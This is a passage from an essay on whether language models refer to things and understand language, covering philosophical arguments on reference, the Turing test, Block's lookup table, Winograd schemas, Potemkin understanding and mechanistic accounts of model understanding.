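Their analysis compares two routes from a question to an answer. Let *W* be the set of ways the world might be. A proposition is then a subset of *W*, containing the cases in which it is true. Let *h* be somebody's situation, including what she knows and what she wants to find out. *P*_human(*h*) is the set of propositions that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and *P*_AI(*h*) is the set that a reader would take from the model's output. The output is sound if

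*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*),

and otherwise it contains a hallucination. A lucky guess therefore counts as a hallucination, while a mistake that all the reliable sources share does not.

Under this standard, ambiguity limits what the model can assert. Suppose a woman in London and a man in Toronto both type "How do I get to Windsor?" and mean different Windsors. Their situations *h*₁ and *h*₂ differ, but the model receives the same words. To be sure of a sound answer, it can assert only what belongs to *P*_human(*h*₁) ∩ *P*_human(*h*₂), which contains very little about which train to take, so it would do better to ask which Windsor the person means.

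Floridi and colleagues rest their case on the model's lack of direct access to the world, which people have through experience. But no living historian has direct access to Napoleon, and historians still refer to him. If a link through other people is enough for historians to do this, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be enough for a model.

The best answer comes from Harnad's dictionary. A historian learned "man" and "hill" by encountering men and hills, and her use of "Napoleon" depends on words like these. A text-only model learned all its words from text. Harnad thinks a speaker must have learned some words first-hand, and on that view the model has bypassed the problem. The problem doesn't arise if, as Kripke thinks, a place in the chain of speakers is enough for reference. Izzy didn't learn any words for outside things first-hand either, so anyone who accepts that he refers to Peano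 has reason to side with Kripke.

### Who is playing the game?

Wittgenstein suggested that we can usually find out what a word means by looking at how people use it. In one of his examples, a builder calls out "Slab!" and his assistant brings him one. Wittgenstein called such activities *language games* because speaking is part of something people do together, and can do better or worse. People use "Windsor" when they buy tickets, give directions and complain about delays. On this view, someone who can use the name in these ways knows what it means, and we don't need to find any further link between the word and the town.

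*Asymmetric Communication* accepts that models have entered these games but holds that only the humans are playing. The person who receives the output decides whether it is correct, and only people answer for the consequences. A model's words count as an answer, or as a reason for doing something, only when somebody takes them as one. The paper draws on Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others may challenge. If the clerk sends a traveller to the wrong Windsor, she can demand an explanation, and people may stop relying on him. A model can print an apology, but it has no standing to lose. The meaning of its "Windsor" therefore arises in the exchange, when the traveller interprets the word and acts on it.

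Better models would not change this argument, because the paper treats being a player as a position in a community rather than an ability that a test could detect. It leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

This is a good account of responsibility but a less convincing account of reference. A railway that put a chatbot on its information desk would be responsible for the chatbot's mistakes. But somebody at the picnic could interpret the ants' trail as a remark about Peano, and that wouldn't make it one. A defender could reply that nobody relies on ants, whereas people consult models and correct them every day. But then the model already plays a quite different part in the practice from the ants. A speaker can also refer to something without bearing much responsibility, as a three-year-old does when she says that Granny lives in Windsor.

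Programs that communicate with other programs raise a further difficulty. Suppose a model books a seat to Windsor by exchanging messages with a railway's computer, and nobody reads the messages. The word "Windsor" in them still determines which ticket the railway issues, so the messages seem to acquire their meaning before the passenger opens the ticket.

### Pictures and tools

Many leading models now convert images, sound and even video into tokens and process these along with words, as Keller and Eisenmann explain. In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that models are now often part of systems that use tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and adapts what it does next.

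Training a model on pictures removes the dictionary objection in its original form. A model that can label photographs of horses and mules does what Harnad called identification, and an octopus trained on captioned photographs could pick out the coconut. Pictures also shorten the chain between the object and the model, because light from Windsor Castle produced the photograph without anybody describing the castle, although somebody still chose where to point the camera and wrote the caption.

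Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that this is enough for reference. They imagine a *sensorigraph*, an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking. Still, it would only be predicting records of other people's lives, much as a language model predicts their sentences. So rich sensory data doesn't guarantee reference, and if testimony is enough for someone to refer to uranium, reference doesn't require such data either. They grant that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does. That would affect how much the network could learn about Windsor, if not whether its word "Windsor" refers to the place.

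Giving a model tools may answer the objection about raters better than giving it pictures. When a model tries to book a train that doesn't run, the booking fails whatever anyone believes about the timetable. If the system learns from such failures, its success depends on how things are, which strengthens the case that its function is to get them right. A robot sent to meet somebody at Windsor station would face a stricter test, because a booking site still replies in text.

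Some objections remain even when a system has cameras and tools. Searle would say that camera images only bring more symbols into the room. The argument from language games also still applies, because a robot that goes to the wrong station can't be held responsible for it as a clerk can. And having cameras or tools doesn't show that a system experiences what it sees.

### Referring to a town and knowing about it

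Whether a model's "Windsor" refers to the town is a separate question from whether the model grasps what the word refers to. Luke's message refers to Peano, though Luke knows next to nothing about him. If reference requires so little knowledge, showing that a model's words refer does little to show that the model understands them. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that they make no claim about understanding, and that grounded representations are probably not sufficient for it.

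Nor does understanding always need reference. Readers of *Middlemarch* follow hundreds of pages about a town that isn't there.

Bender and Koller's octopus combines the two questions. Its failure to recognise a coconut may show that its word "coconut" refers to nothing, or only that it knows too little about coconuts. Externalists have a good reply to the first charge, since the octopus learned the word from people who used it for coconuts. But even if the word refers, the octopus still can't help the islander with the catapult. The second charge is about what the octopus can do with the word, and the evidence that Piantadosi and Hill collect is more useful for answering it than the chain of speakers who passed the word on. This ability also comes in degrees, since a system may know that coconuts are hard and grow on palms but be unable to find one on a beach.

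The externalists seem to be right that "Windsor" in a model's output can refer to Windsor, since the name does so even on a photocopied timetable. Whether the model itself refers to the town is less clear, because that depends on whether it has the modest intention that Kripke's chain requires. Grasping what the name stands for takes more, including telling the two Windsors apart, knowing roughly where each one is, and noticing when a question about one makes sense only for the other. Unlike a timetable, which can do none of this, a model can ask a traveller whether she wants the Windsor with the castle.

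## How can one judge whether a system understands?

A model that asks a traveller which Windsor she means may have understood her, or its developers may have trained it to ask this about any place name that two towns share. One good reply fits both explanations, so a tester has to look for questions that a system without understanding would probably get wrong.

### Questions with known answers

Ostapov thought that simple and logical questions would be enough to judge whether a system understands. Four simple questions about the shooting (who shot the girl, whom the man shot, when and where) cover every role in the sentence, so a program that answers them correctly has probably recorded the whole fact. A logical question, such as why the girl is dead, requires an inference. Ostapov's program answers "as man shot girl", although the text never mentions her death.

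Matching words is an easier way to pass the simple questions. All nine that Ostapov printed about the captain and the sailor reuse a verb from the story. The story contains "The captain ordered the men to save the man", and one question is "Who ordered the men?" A program could search for "ordered the men" and print whatever came before it, without recording who did what. "Who gave the crew their instructions?" would be a better question. Answers to logical questions are harder to fake because the text doesn't contain them, but somebody who knows the questions in advance can still store the answers in the program.

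### Turing's game and Block's table

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Interrogators can ask about anything and follow up a vague answer, so they can test all three aspects of understanding. They would soon identify a machine that took "Can you tell me a joke?" for a question about its abilities.

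The Turing test also measures things other than understanding. The machine has to hide how fast it can multiply, and it can do well by lowering the interrogator's expectations. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges at a contest in London. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) calls it clearly non-intelligent. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators who chatted with the language model GPT-4.5 and a person side by side took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The model had instructions to play a certain kind of young person, and without them its score fell well below half. It presumably understood its interrogators equally well either way, so the difference must have come from its acting.

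The philosopher Ned Block raised a more basic objection in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but Block thought it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on what happens inside it as well as what it says.

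Nobody could build this machine. If a conversation has twenty exchanges, and the interrogator could sensibly type any of 1,000 things each time, the table needs 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ entries. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, and his example works as an argument against *defining* understanding by behaviour. It is a much weaker argument against using behaviour as evidence of understanding. A real machine that keeps up a long conversation on subjects the interrogator chooses can't be looking up whole conversations. It might still rely on many smaller shortcuts, which the next well-known test was designed to rule out.

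### Trophies and suitcases

Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, gave this example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing programs on such pairs of sentences, which he called *Winograd schemas*. He wanted a test that was easier to mark than Turing's and harder to cheat on. In his best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the program has to identify what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

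Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, list the conditions a pair had to meet. People should find both sentences so easy that they hardly notice the ambiguity. Broad categories mustn't give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails because pills can't be pregnant, so the restrictions in LEIBNIZ's dictionary could have resolved "they". Common associations mustn't give the answer away either, which excludes a sentence about a racing car that overtakes a school bus because "it was going so fast".

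Each program saw only one sentence from a pair, chosen at random. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the nearest noun", is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. Levesque and his colleagues thought a program could do much better only by using knowledge of the world, for example that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container too small. Good pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of the original collection, at a steady three pairs an hour.

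| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entrants in the only contest | 58% |
| 2018 | Network built by Trinh and Le | 63.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with further training | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, an improved BERT, with further training | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% |

The contest used 60 similar pronoun problems from books and the press, while the other scores come from a standard set of 273 sentences. People scored about 92% on part of that set.

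To get the 2018 result, Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used the network to calculate which version was more probable, "the trophy is too large" or "the suitcase is too large". Later teams used bigger models and trained them on similar problems. Paid online workers wrote the roughly 44,000 problems in WinoGrande, the largest such collection.

Some of the success came from flaws in the test. Researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the model must decide which of the two has to be repaired. It can choose the roof simply because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Other sentences had probably leaked into the training text. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for their choice.

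Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was, as they had intended, easy for people and easy to mark, but that it did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret the pronoun, a program would have to use it too. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues now prefer tasks such as answering open questions about a long document, or doing something new from spoken instructions, though these are harder to mark.

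Their more pessimistic remarks about common sense concern the models of 2022 and earlier, and models have improved greatly since then. Their point about the test still holds. A score of 90% doesn't show whether a model knows how things fit into suitcases or used a trick. The model could have learned how things fit from its training text, which includes many descriptions of people packing.

Another way to test understanding is to reword the sentences. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that when researchers paraphrased WinoGrande sentences to put the missing word at the end, every model they tested did worse, on every category of common-sense knowledge. Memorisation of the published sentences can't be the whole cause, because scores also fell on the part of WinoGrande whose answers its creators had kept back. Moving the word to the end can make a sentence clumsy, which may explain some of the drop,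 but clumsy wording would hardly put off a person who knew why the trophy wouldn't fit.

### Defining a rhyme scheme and writing one

Rewording tests whether a system can do the same task again. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether success at one task carries over to another. "Potemkin" refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

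"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts by explaining why exams work for people. Let *X* be all the statements and examples relevant to a concept such as the haiku. An interpretation *f* sorts them into valid and invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will make the same mistake with every haiku. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a *keystone*, that no person answers correctly without having *f\**. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, it may answer the whole keystone correctly and still have the wrong interpretation.

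One study first tested understanding by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to use each concept they had correctly defined.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
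| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the first rate so that 1 corresponds to guessing, since a model that guesses is right half the time. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completes such a poem with words that don't rhyme and, when asked, says that they don't.

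In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. The judgment contradicted the original answer in about 11% of cases on average, but in 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The weakest part of the study is its claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to a human group, but relied on examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyming poem is a convincing example. But some of the psychology tasks involved judging whether a post on an internet forum showed a particular bias, and people who can define the bias may well disagree. Teachers also know plenty of pupils who can recite a definition but not use it. The researchers partly accept this,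 and tried adding correct uses of the concept to the keystone. This helped only modestly, but their standard was strict, since a model then had to answer ten more questions without a mistake. A model that is right nine times out of ten would pass only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

### Tests made for people

Failure at a human exam, like success, may be weak evidence of whether a model understands. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish *performance*, how well a system does on a task, from *competence*, its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A pupil who cheats performs well without competence, while a nervous pupil may be competent but perform badly. They complain that researchers readily compare a model with the cheat but seldom consider that it might be like the nervous pupil.

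A competent model could fail a test in several ways. The task may require an extra skill. For example, a small model may assign higher probability to grammatical sentences but fail when asked which of two sentences is better English. The model may also do too little computation before it answers. Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can process a text repeatedly before answering, was given a WinoGrande sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few passes the model favoured "jars", and after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Finally, a competing process can interfere, as when a network that has learned a general method for addition still produces answers it memorised earlier.

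Comparisons between models and people can be unfair too. In one study, people beat language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model isn't really competent if it works differently from us. They accept that a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new sums. But a network with a general method is competent even if no person would add that way. This is a sensible use of Block's example. The table fails because it can't go beyond its entries, not because it is unlike a brain.

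Defenders of a model risk excusing every failure by imagining some hidden obstacle. The glow-stick case is persuasive because the researchers removed the obstacle and the answer changed. Until someone does the same for another failure, that failure should count against the model, though not conclusively. Hidden competence is also of little use to people if the obstacle is always present when they use the system.

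### Many mechanisms, one answer

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann argue that we can't avoid these difficulties by giving up the word "understand". Even if their doctor with the puzzling case calls the model a pattern-matcher, she still has to know whether it matches superficial patterns in medical prose or patterns that follow the causes of the disease. Only the second kind deserves her trust, so she is still distinguishing between understanding and its absence. She can't settle the matter with a score of 95% on a medical benchmark, because her case is unusual and she doesn't know which of the benchmark's cases resemble it.

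Someone judging whether a model understands would do better to know how it reached its answer, but there may be no single way. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is about 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. If someone then asks how it did the sum, the model describes carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That method works, but the model didn't use it. Queloz and Beckmann call it *polyphony* when many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to one answer. Being able to explain a procedure and being able to carry it out usually go together in a person, but different mechanisms may be responsible for each in a model.

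They therefore reinterpret the ABAB poem. Something in GPT-4o evidently represented the rhyme scheme, since the model could explain it and spot its own mistake, but this didn't control what it wrote. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if four conditions hold:

1. It contains *sound circuitry* for the task, meaning internal states and steps that match the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers.
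2. The case activates that circuitry.
3. The circuitry is applied correctly to the case.
4. It controls the output, instead of losing out to worse mechanisms.

A network trained to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis shows how a model can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The turns it predicted were nearly always legal, but some implied streets that couldn't exist, and the researchers who tested it concluded that it had nothing like the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its activations. The network made errors on unusually long journeys because it stopped tracking the taxi's position correctly. Conversely, a version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews reliably was using the actors' names, and changing a name often changed the classification.

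This account also explains what is wrong with Block's machine. Its table contains the right replies, but nothing in the table stands for what the conversation is about, so the machine would have nothing to guide it through a conversation that the programmers had left out.

Philosophers who think that understanding requires experience will say that Queloz and Beckmann have defined trustworthiness rather than understanding, which is a fair description of their aim. In practice, few people can inspect the circuitry of the largest models, and even those who can may miss part of it. Researchers who searched GPT-2 for the circuit behind one task found several that overlapped very little, each sufficient by itself. If a known circuit is idle, another may be performing the task. Where nobody can look inside, Queloz and Beckmann recommend testing the system on new cases and varying both the details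 that should affect its answers and those that shouldn't.

The account's examples mostly concern subjects such as medicine and arithmetic, but much of it also applies to sentences. For a sentence, the circuitry has to match the situation the speaker describes, what she assumes and what she wants. The hearer's interpretation is correct if she would accept it for their shared purpose. Since a model may use separate mechanisms for different abilities, evidence that it has grasped the facts in a sentence doesn't show that it has grasped what the speaker assumes or wants.

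### "Even Maria paid on time"

Suppose Boris hasn't paid this term's fee for his choir, and the treasurer says to him, "Even Maria paid on time." The treasurer is stating that Maria paid by the due date. "Even" adds the assumption that Maria was one of the least likely to do so, compared with Anna, Clara and the other singers. On the usual view, this assumption doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. If Maria is actually the most punctual singer in the choir, the treasurer has said something true in a very odd way. The treasurer is also rebuking Boris, though the sentence doesn't mention him, because he has little excuse if even Maria managed to pay.

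The table sets the three aspects against three kinds of evidence.

| Aspect | Answers | Rewording and changed context | Internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive: Maria paid on time | Did Maria pay? Was she late? | The answers stay the same for "Even Maria met the deadline" but not for "Even Maria nearly paid on time" | Swapping the patterns that link Maria and Anna to their payments swaps the answers about them |
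| Communicative: she was unlikely to | Whom did the treasurer expect to pay late? | The assumption disappears without "even" and reverses in "Even Maria didn't pay on time" | Changing the pattern for what the treasurer expected changes that answer, but not whether Maria paid |
| Pragmatic: a rebuke to Boris | What should Boris say or do now? | The rebuke disappears if Boris has already paid | Changing the pattern for the treasurer's aim turns an apology into small talk |

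The questions in the column of answers are the easiest to ask, but also the easiest to pass by luck. A program that ignored "even" could still say correctly whether Maria paid. The wording of a question can also give the answer away. "Is the treasurer annoyed with Boris?" suggests that she is, so it is better to have the model reply as Boris and see whether it apologises. This tests producing language as well as interpreting it, and a model can be better at one than the other.

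Changing the sentence or its context makes a lucky correct answer less likely. The negative version is especially useful because a model that had merely learned to connect "even" with a low opinion of the person named would get it backwards. "Even Maria didn't pay on time" implies that Maria was one of the people most likely to pay. A tester can vary the rebuke too. If the treasurer says the original sentence to Clara, who paid weeks ago, she is probably just remarking on how well the collection has gone. If she tells Boris "Maria's paid, you know", she still rebukes him but no longer implies a low opinion of Maria. A tester should write new examples instead of borrowing famous ones. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which large models passed a well-known puzzle about what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes failed altered versions.

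Evidence about mechanisms is the hardest to get. Researchers have already done something close to the experiment in the cognitive row, by swapping the part of the activations that tied two people to their countries and occupations. The experiment in the communicative row would need to be more selective. If editing the model's representation of what the treasurer expected also changed its representation of whether Maria had paid, the model would probably not be keeping the fact and the assumption apart. The experiment on the treasurer's aim is harder still, because researchers would first have to find a pattern that means "rebuke" and not just "unpaid bill". An edit that has no effect doesn't prove that the model lacks the representation, since another mechanism may have taken over.

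A system may do well in some cells and badly in others, so the results should not be added up into one score. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) offers a logic for comparing how well two people understand why something is true. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit meets the standard for a classroom but not for a seminar in astrophysics. In Wei's logic, anyone who meets a demanding standard also meets the easier ones. That is a reasonable simplification for people but a risky one for models, which may explain a thing well and then fail to do it, as GPT-4o did with its poem. The standards for understanding Maria's sentence don't fall into a single order from easy to demanding either. A model could recognise the rebuke from the unpaid fee alone and miss what "even" implies about Maria.

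People don't always show whether they understand either. If Boris replies "Good for her", the treasurer can't tell whether he missed the rebuke or understood it but still doesn't intend to pay.
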